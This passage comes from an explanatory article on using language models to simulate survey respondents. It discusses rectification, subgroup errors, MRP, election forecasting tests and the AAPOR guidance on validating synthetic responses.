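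Training on survey data has helped less in other tests. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, trained models on SubPOP and had them answer two Pew questions as individual respondents. The average answers were off by 45% and 33% of the true value, compared with 48% and 31% for models given only a demographic prompt. SubPOP trains a model to predict the distribution of answers in a broad group, which may not help it answer as one person with 25 attributes. *MindVote* (2025), a benchmark built from social media polls, found that survey-trained models did worse on those polls. Good results on new survey questions may therefore not extend to other ways of asking for opinions.

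### Correcting an average with real answers

Rectification accepts that the model is wrong and measures by how much. The researcher asks a small random sample of real people the question, simulates the same people, and compares the answers. In prediction-powered inference, the best-known version, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ).

The first term is the average simulated answer for N people whose real answers are unknown. The second is the average difference between the real answer y and the simulated answer ŷ for the n people who were interviewed. If simulated support is 60% in the large sample, and the interviewed people's real support is 11 points lower than their simulated support, the estimate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

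This removes bias because the model's average error is the same in both terms. If its answers are too high by b, the first term is too high by b and the second is, on average, −b. As long as the real respondents are a random sample of the same population, even a very bad model leaves the estimate unbiased, though less precise.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(ŷ) / N + Var(y − ŷ) / n.

With enough simulated people, the first part of the variance nearly disappears. An ordinary poll of the same n people has a variance of Var(y) / n, so the simulation helps only if the differences y − ŷ vary less than the real answers y.

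Krsteski and colleagues compared this method with a version that multiplies every simulated answer by a number λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the estimate is an ordinary poll, and when it is 1, it is the formula above. With the best choice of λ and a very large N, the variance is

(1 − ρ²) × Var(y) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. For the correlation of about 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, 100 interviews become worth about 104. To double the value of the interviews, the correlation would have to be 0.71.

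The results fit this calculation. Krsteski and colleagues used the two Pew questions and a national nutrition survey, NHANES, which recorded how many calories people consumed in a day. Before rectification, the average error was between 35% and 86%, depending on the simulation method. Rectification with 100 real respondents reduced it to between 3% and 5%. But the average gain in effective sample size was only 1% to 7%, and the best single result was 14%. The method set λ to average values between 0.05 and 0.30, so the final estimates relied mainly on the 100 people. When λ was fixed at 1, the simulation made the estimates less precise than a poll of those people alone.

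Rectification also needs answers from real people to every question it corrects, so it cannot help with a question nobody has asked. It corrects an estimate without changing the simulated people's answers, which are no more consistent with one another than before.

### One pilot survey, several remedies

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the remedies using a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation. The researchers used the answers of 74 people as a pilot and tried to reproduce those of the other 1,392. Each person had rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims. The researchers measured discernment, or how well a person tells true claims from false ones, as the difference between that person's average ratings for the true and false claims.

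They scored simulations in three ways. Structural fidelity compares how strongly twelve traits, such as age and trust in intuition, are associated with discernment in real and simulated people. A perfect score is 1. Marginal fidelity is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment, so lower is better. Individual fidelity is the correlation between people's discernment and that of their simulated counterparts.

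| Method | Structural | Marginal (error) | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, all claims in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Persona, one claim per prompt | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Persona and five pilot respondents, all claims in one prompt | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Persona and five pilot respondents, one claim per prompt | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Model trained on the pilot, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
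| Model trained on the pilot, answers chosen by an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The third method ranked second on distribution but last on structure. The trained model with a classifier scored best on all three axes, but its structural and individual scores were not clearly better than those of the simple persona with one claim per prompt.

That model's results varied much more across groups. Its structural score was 0.40 among conservatives and 0.85 overall, and its individual correlation was 0.17 among conservatives and 0.37 overall. If the pilot had the same political mix as the rest of the survey, it included only about 11 conservatives for the model to learn from. However, the structural score among conservatives is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.65. Individual correlations also tend to be lower within a single political group than overall, because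 differences between groups no longer contribute to them.

Rectification produces only averages, so Choi and colleagues could not score it on the three axes. The true average rating of false claims was 2.04. Rectification improved the least accurate simulation, moving its average from 1.77 to 2.12, but it also moved two simulations that had been almost exactly right, at 2.02 and 2.06, to 2.11. All four corrected averages were within 0.01 of one another, probably because they shared the sampling error of the same 74 people.

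The statistical method could not properly correct models trained on the pilot. A model that has memorized the pilot responses makes no errors on them, so the average difference between its answers and the real ones is zero, and the method subtracts nothing. Researchers who want to use both training and correction need responses from different people for each. In a test with 1,000 real responses, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

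### Why a national correction leaves group errors in place

A national correction moves every group by the same amount. If the model's error is e in one group and ē on average across the population, the group's error after a perfect national correction is

e − ē.

In the earlier example with exaggerated parties, the errors of +25 and −25 points average to zero, so rectification would leave every estimate unchanged, no matter how many people the researcher interviewed.

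A national correction can also make a group's estimate worse. Krsteski and colleagues applied such a correction to a trained model's calorie estimates and checked seven groups.

| Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% |
| White | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Black | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Income $35,000 to $44,999 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
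| Income $100,000 and over | 8.3% | 5.5% |

National correction reduced the error for six groups but increased the error for women by more than half. The model had probably erred in opposite directions for men and women, so a shift that improved the estimate for men moved the estimate for women further from their real answers. National correction works well for groups whose errors resemble the national error, but researchers can't identify those groups without real answers from them.

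Correcting each group separately, using only its own members, removes the bias but leaves very few people to measure it with. The standard error of a correction is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between real and simulated answers and n is the number of group members surveyed. The next table assumes a survey of 1,500 people and s = 0.45. Real answers to an evenly divided yes-or-no question have a standard deviation of 0.5, so an s of 0.45 assumes a simulation that predicts people considerably better than Peng's twins did.

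| Group's share of the public | Members in the survey | Standard error with the simulation | Standard error from the real answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 25% | 375 | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 10% | 150 | 3.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 2% | 30 | 8.2 points | 9.1 points |

For the group that makes up 2% of the population, the margin of error is about 16 points even with the simulation. If the model's original error for that group was 5 points, correcting it would usually make the estimate worse. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take 225 members of the group, which would require a random survey of about 11,250 people. A survey that large would give a reasonable estimate without any simulation.

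### Borrowing a correction from other groups

Using errors measured in other groups would make a small group's correction more precise. Pooling ten groups of 30 people reduces the standard error in the example from 8.2 points to 2.6, but it assumes that the model makes roughly the same error in all ten.

Doudkin tested this idea on the life-events questions, using the thirty groups from the follow-up. The models predicted fairly well which groups were more likely to have experienced an event. For a typical event, the correlation between real and simulated differences across groups was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.86 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But their estimates for a given event tended to be too high in every group or too low in every group, by an average of about 4.5 points.

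An error shared by all groups is easy to correct. For each event, Doudkin calculated the average error in a few groups with known results, then subtracted it from the estimates for the remaining groups. The table gives the average error in the remaining groups, in percentage points, when the models answered with probabilities. It also includes the national percentages as a baseline, with and without the same kind of correction.

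| Groups with known results | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | National percentages | National percentages, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 5.09 | 4.85 | – |
| 1 | 5.62 | 3.52 | 4.85 | 6.49 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 2.90 | 4.84 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 4.42 | 2.77 | 4.87 | 4.98 |

After correction with ten known groups, both models were more accurate than the national percentages, though Haiku 4.5's advantage was less than half a point. The same correction did not improve the national percentages, so the models must have contributed some information about how groups differ. When the simulated people ticked answers instead of giving probabilities, the correction reduced their errors, but they were still about 7 points.

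Doudkin designed this analysis after seeing earlier results and describes it as exploratory. He chose the thirty groups to cover a wide range of differences from the national figures, which probably makes the correlations stronger than they would be in a random selection. A shared correction also can't fix an error specific to one group. If a model reverses the views of a small minority, for example, subtracting the average error of ten other groups won't correct the reversal.

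The national percentages are also an easy baseline to beat. Statisticians use small-area estimation to estimate results for groups with few respondents. These methods typically use a regression to predict each group's answers from attributes it shares with other groups, and rely more on a group's own respondents when there are many of them. Doudkin did not compare the corrected models with any such method, so we don't know whether a language model would add anything to what ordinary statistics could learn from the same ten groups.

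## When are national totals enough, and what should be checked when they are not?

Some decisions depend only on a national total. A broadcaster choosing which of two issues to cover may need to know only which one worries more people. If a simulation is wrong about young and old viewers but the errors cancel out in the national total, the broadcaster still makes the right choice. A test that required accurate subgroups would reject a simulation that was adequate for this decision.

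Human surveys are inaccurate too, and their results for small groups come from so few people that they make poor benchmarks. Defenders of silicon sampling can use both facts to excuse small errors in a simulation, but rarely errors of 15 or 30 points.

### Decisions that need only a total

The research company Strat7 compared synthetic and human surveys in July 2026. According to Research Live's *Synthetic data survey responses 'significantly different' to humans, finds study*, the headline results differed by only two to three points on average, but the synthetic data failed on subgroups, market segments and changes over time. A client who needed only the headline results could reasonably have accepted the synthetic data.

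That client would still need the same mix of people each time, because errors that cancel in one population may not cancel in another. In the earlier example with exaggerated parties, errors of +25 and −25 points cancel because the parties are equally large. In a state where 70% of people belong to the party with the positive error, the total is off by

0.70 × 25 − 0.30 × 25 = 10 points.

Accurate national totals are weak evidence about totals for a state, a shop's customers or the people likely to vote, because errors that cancel out nationally may not cancel out within those groups. They may not cancel out on the next question either, so a user needs to see accurate totals on many questions similar to the one that matters.

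### Human panels also disagree

The best evidence for the defenders' second point comes from a 2026 study by Michael Muthukrishna, of the London School of Economics and New York University, and Ben Warner, a co-founder of the company Electric Twin. They gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK through seven online services and compared the answers with those of Electric Twin's synthetic audience. Two of the services were volunteer panels, one was the research site Prolific, two were companies that combine several sources, and two recruited people through Facebook and Instagram. The questions covered household finances, grocery shopping, social media and British military involvement in Ukraine.

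Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that the human samples differed significantly on all seven main questions. Estimates of voting intention varied by up to 20 points. No service was best at everything, and the synthetic audience fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. According to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, the paper suggests using synthetic audiences before research with humans.

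The spread among the seven services is a good reason not to treat any single online panel as the truth, but falling within that range is a weak test of a simulation. An eighth human service comparable to the other seven would fall within their range 75% of the time, because it would have a 6 in 8 chance of being neither the highest nor the lowest on a given question. A program that repeated the average of the seven services would fall within the range every time without simulating anyone.

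Falling within the range is also much more impressive when the range is narrow. Weighting the samples by age, gender, education and past vote reduced the differences between services by more than 80%. If the 20-point difference shrank by that much, it would be under 4 points. Neither news report makes clear whether the synthetic audience was compared with the wide range or the narrow one, and neither gives results for subgroups.

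Muthukrishna and Warner registered the study's design in advance and used an outside polling firm for the fieldwork. But Electric Twin paid for the study, and both authors hold shares in the company.

Human panels can also be right on average and wrong about differences between people. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* found that weighting could recover the average effect of an experimental treatment, but not how the effect varied from person to person. A researcher who needs accurate subgroups should therefore distrust cheap human panels as well, and look for a better benchmark rather than accept a simulation with the same fault.

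### How much of a gap is noise?

Suppose a group is evenly divided on a question and a survey interviews n of its members at random. The typical size of the survey's own error, ignoring its direction, is

√(2/π) × √(0.25/n) ≈ 0.4/√n.

With 100 people, this is 4 points, so even a perfect simulation would appear to be off by about that much. The table shows how often sampling noise alone would produce a larger gap.

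| Group members interviewed | Typical error from sampling | Chance of a gap of 15 points or more | Chance of a gap of 30 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 400 | 2.0 points | practically zero | practically zero |

Sampling noise could plausibly explain a gap of 15 points if the survey included only 30 members of the group. It cannot explain the median error of 33 points that Shor and colleagues found among Republicans, because their survey included 4,804 Republicans. Even among the 121 Black Republicans in the survey, noise would typically produce an error of under 4 points, but the average gap was 27.

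A researcher who has results for many questions or groups can also subtract the noise. On average,

squared gap = squared error of the simulation + sampling variance of the survey.

With 100 people per group, the standard error is 5 points, so the sampling variance is 5² = 25. If the root-mean-square gap (the square root of the average squared gap) is 6 points, the simulation's own error is √(36 − 25) = 3.3 points, so sampling noise makes the error look almost twice as large as it is. If the gap is 15 points, the simulation's own error is √(225 − 25) = 14.1 points, so noise adds only about 1 point.

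Defenders have a better case when critics single out the group with the largest error. Among 20 separate groups of 100 people each, the largest error from sampling alone would average about 11 points. A report of the worst group's error should therefore include the largest error expected from a perfect simulation.

### Forecasting and measuring

A forecast predicts a future outcome, such as the number of votes a candidate will receive, while a measurement estimates something that is supposed to exist now, such as the share of voters who prefer that candidate. Recht points out that a forecaster does not have to talk to anybody. Some experts predict elections from economic growth, the president's approval rating and which candidate already holds the office.

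Someone who uses a silicon sample only to forecast an election can therefore judge it by totals, because officials will eventually count the votes. The simulated voters do not need to resemble real ones. But there is no official count of the public's opinions on zoning or immigration, so a user who wants to measure them needs some reason to believe that the simulated answers are the ones people would give.

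In November 2026, the polling company Verasight published *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a forecasting test in which the language model could not have remembered the result. The researchers simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. They drew the personas from a model of the electorate that matched the 2024 election results and national figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol then gave each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

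| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance around that lean. Without the lean, the errors would have been √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the polls. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error therefore came from the synthetic forecast's stronger Republican lean. Fourteen races in one year are too few to show that polls will always be more accurate, and Verasight has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human surveys. But the polls did better on all three measures, even though this should have been a favorable test for the simulation because models are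 trained on a great deal of text about elections.

Groups of simulated voters mostly differed from each other in the same direction as groups in a large survey of real voters, with a correlation of 0.79 across groups. However, the differences were too small, and the errors were largest for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. Someone forecasting the winner could ignore these problems, but a campaign deciding which of these groups to persuade would need to account for them.

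Models have done better at forecasting experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. According to a commentary from QUT, an Australian university, combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. These results strongly support using simulations to decide which experiments to run, but they do not validate the simulated people, because an average effect can be right when the effects in different groups are wrong.

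### What statistics can do with the same interviews

A researcher who needs results for small groups does not have to choose between a noisy survey and a simulation. Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, is a standard form of the small-area estimation mentioned earlier. Political scientists use it to estimate opinion in each US state from a national poll. It has three steps:

1. Divide the population into narrow cells, such as women aged 30 to 39 with a degree in Ohio.
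2. Use a regression on the survey answers to predict support in each cell from its attributes.
3. Weight each cell's prediction by the number of people in it, usually from a census, and add up the cells that make up the group of interest.

With Nⱼ for the number of people in cell j and pⱼ for its predicted support, the estimate for a group is

Σ Nⱼ × pⱼ / Σ Nⱼ.

The regression is "multilevel" because it combines a cell's own answers with what similar cells suggest, a technique called partial pooling. Roughly, the weight on a cell's own answers is

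n / (n + s²/τ²),

where n is the number of people interviewed in the cell, s² is the variance of their answers, and τ is how far real cells typically differ from the regression's predictions. If s² is 0.25 and τ is 10 points, s²/τ² is 25. A cell with 100 people then gets 80% of its estimate from its own answers, while a cell with five gets 17%. If four of those five people support a policy and similar cells suggest 60%, the estimate is 63%, not 80%.

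The regression in MRP has to be fitted to real people's answers, because the final step corrects only the mix of people, which a silicon sample usually gets right already. Researchers at Prolific, which sells human samples, applied MRP to simulated answers. It did not remove the remaining error, and no method matched a second human sample, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

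Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared MRP with simulated respondents. The benchmark was a Korean survey of 8,675 people about their use of services such as YouTube, divided into 14 groups by sex and age. Kim repeatedly drew samples of 50 to 800 people and estimated the results for each group. With 100 interviews, MRP was as accurate as simple group averages would be with about 384.

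In a harder test, Kim removed one group at a time from the sample and estimated its results from the remaining groups. The table gives the average error for the removed group when a Gemini model played the personas.

| Method | 50 real respondents | 800 real respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers alone | 13.7 points | 13.7 points |
| MRP | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| MRP with simulated answers as an extra predictor | 8.3 points | 3.7 points |

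The simulated answers were poor estimates on their own, but they improved MRP. The regression could use the differences between simulated groups without relying on the simulated percentages being accurate, much like Doudkin's correction of a shared error. This is some of the best evidence that simulations contain useful information about groups nobody has interviewed. But Kim designed the combined method after seeing the earlier results, and personas simulated by another model, EXAONE, helped much less. Another limitation is that the survey measured media habits, which may be easier to predict than opinions.

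An even simpler method, repeating the previous year's results for each group, had an error of 3.7 points, lower than that of any method that used only 50 or 100 new interviews. The comparison was not fair, because the previous survey had 9,699 respondents, but a researcher who already has such a survey should use it.

### Validating an imagined study

Suppose a national transport agency plans to stop accepting cash on buses. It wants to use a silicon sample to find out whether the public supports the change. A sufficient validation would go through these steps:

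1. Name the decision and the groups it depends on. The agency will go ahead only if more than half of the public and at least 30% of every affected group support the change. One of those groups is people without smartphones. Karpas describes rules by Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, that also take account of risk. Under these rules, a political party could use simulated voters for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to join an alliance. The agency's decision would be costly to reverse, so it needs strong evidence.
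2. Check that the personas include those groups. Kim's "teenagers" were all 19, because the persona collection contained nobody younger, while the real group was aged 10 to 19. The agency's personas must specify who has a smartphone.
3. Fix the model, prompts, answer format, groups and pass mark before seeing the human answers. This stops the agency from trying set-ups until one matches. Kim registered seven predictions in advance, and only one held up completely.
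4. Use questions with no published results. The agency should write several about its own plans, since the model may know what polls have found about cash in general.
5. Compare the simulation with simpler methods and with a second human sample. The simpler methods should include a no-persona query, the national result applied to every group, a lookup table based on demographics, and MRP.
6. Report the worst group as well as the average, and allow for sampling noise.
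7. Check the spread of answers and how they fit together if the agency will use them that way, for instance to find out whether the same people oppose cashless buses and higher fares.
8. Repeat the test when the model changes. Verasight notes that Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same prompt over three months.

The next table gives invented results for support. Smartphone users under 65 make up 75% of the public, smartphone users 65 and over 15%, and people without a smartphone 10%. The lookup table uses an earlier survey that recorded age and sex but not smartphone use.

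| | Public | Smartphone, under 65 | Smartphone, 65 or over | No smartphone | Largest group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark survey | 62% | 70% | 50% | 20% | |
| Silicon sample | 64% | 68% | 52% | 50% | 30 points |
| National result for every group | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 42 points |
| Lookup table | 64% | 67% | 52% | 55% | 35 points |
| MRP | 62% | 69% | 53% | 27% | 7 points |
| Second human sample | 63% | 71% | 47% | 23% | 3 points |

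The silicon sample gets the total within 2 points and beats the two simplest baselines on the worst group. But the agency would still make the wrong decision by relying on it, because it puts support among people without smartphones well above the 30% limit when actual support is below it. MRP is off by 7 points for this group but leads to the right decision.

An average could have hidden the silicon sample's 30-point gap in the smallest group, because the average gap weighted by group size is only 0.75 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 30 = 4.8 points. A small average error can also hide a large error in one group when using MRP, so the agency should check MRP's worst group too. With 800 interviews and no missing groups, Kim's MRP estimates were off by 3.0 points on average but by 19.5 points in the worst group. Their 95% intervals contained the real figure only 82% of the time.

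The choice of score also matters when judging national totals. In the Prolific study, the method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular answer. A seller could make a poor method look good by reporting only how often it identified the most popular answer.

For the seventh step, comparing questions in pairs may not be enough. Lam and colleagues mapped survey answers, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to choose both. The map for simulated Singaporeans looked little like the one for real people, even though the simulated averages were moderately accurate.

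### Cheap checks and professional guidance

The agency can run some checks before paying for any interviews. One is a stricter version of the neutral-rating test by Neumann and colleagues, described earlier. It requires the neutral rating to fall at about the same relative position between men's and women's ratings on every claim. If the neutral rating is halfway between them on one claim, it implies a population that is half male, so it should be about halfway on the other claims too. Only 19 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed.

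Passing one check does not mean a simulation will pass another. Neumann and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a small set of human ratings, after which its gender differences were consistent with human data on every topic. But its pass rate on the simpler version of the neutral-rating test fell to 19%, from 44% with an ordinary persona prompt. These checks can save the agency the cost of testing a hopeless simulation, but they could not have revealed that support among people without smartphones was 20% rather than 50%.

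The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, commissioned a task force report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, which came out in May 2026. In it, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) consider simulated respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They are fairly comfortable with using them to find faults in a questionnaire, more worried about using them to fill gaps in human data, and most worried about using them to replace people entirely. They prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because the method does not sample anyone.

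The report recommends evaluating four things:

- validity, or whether the model is doing the intended task
- performance, or how well it does the task
- sensitivity, or whether the results survive changes to the prompt, the inputs or the model
- reliability, or whether repeated runs give much the same results

It also requires researchers to disclose what they used AI for, how many humans responded, and how they validated the results. Rothschild and colleagues expect future evaluations to examine subgroups and the relationships between answers, not only single questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* compares validation studies on similar criteria, and also on whether they test a persona against held-out answers from the same real person.

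AAPOR's framework sets no universal pass mark, which is sensible because a broadcaster and a transport agency can tolerate different errors. But a seller can then validate a simulation on national totals and disclose this, and the client may still use it for subgroups. Naming the groups and baselines for validation in advance prevents this.

Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in their *Nature* essay, *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*. They see the replacement of human respondents as a real threat to survey research, but point out that the field has adapted to new technology before. The essay presents no new data, and five of its nine authors served on the AAPOR task force, so it is not independent support for the task force's conclusions.

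### Small groups still have to be interviewed

Validating a simulation of a small group requires interviewing members of that group, an expense the simulation was meant to avoid. By the survey-planning formula used earlier, an 80% chance of detecting an error in an evenly divided group takes 49 interviews if the error is 20 points, 196 if it is 10 points and 784 if it is 5 points. Rejecting a very bad simulation therefore takes far fewer interviews than showing that a simulation is good. If the group makes up 2% of the public, a random survey would need about 39,200 people to include 784 members. Recruiting the group directly costs less, but the people who are easiest to recruit may not be typical. For instance, an online panel would miss many of the people without smartphones.

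The agency could spread the cost by interviewing 200 members of the group once and asking them 30 questions. Comparing their answers with the simulated ones would show how large the simulation's errors usually are for this group, and the agency could use those errors to set a margin of error for later simulated questions. This works only if the later questions resemble the first 30. Morris and colleagues found an error about seven times as large on a recent event as on the congressional vote, so a margin based on one kind of question could be far too narrow for another.

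Rothschild and colleagues suspect that simulated answers are less accurate for groups that cost more to reach, which are also the groups where simulation would probably save the most money. Members of these groups answer fewer surveys, so a model has fewer published results to learn from and researchers have fewer real answers to check it against.
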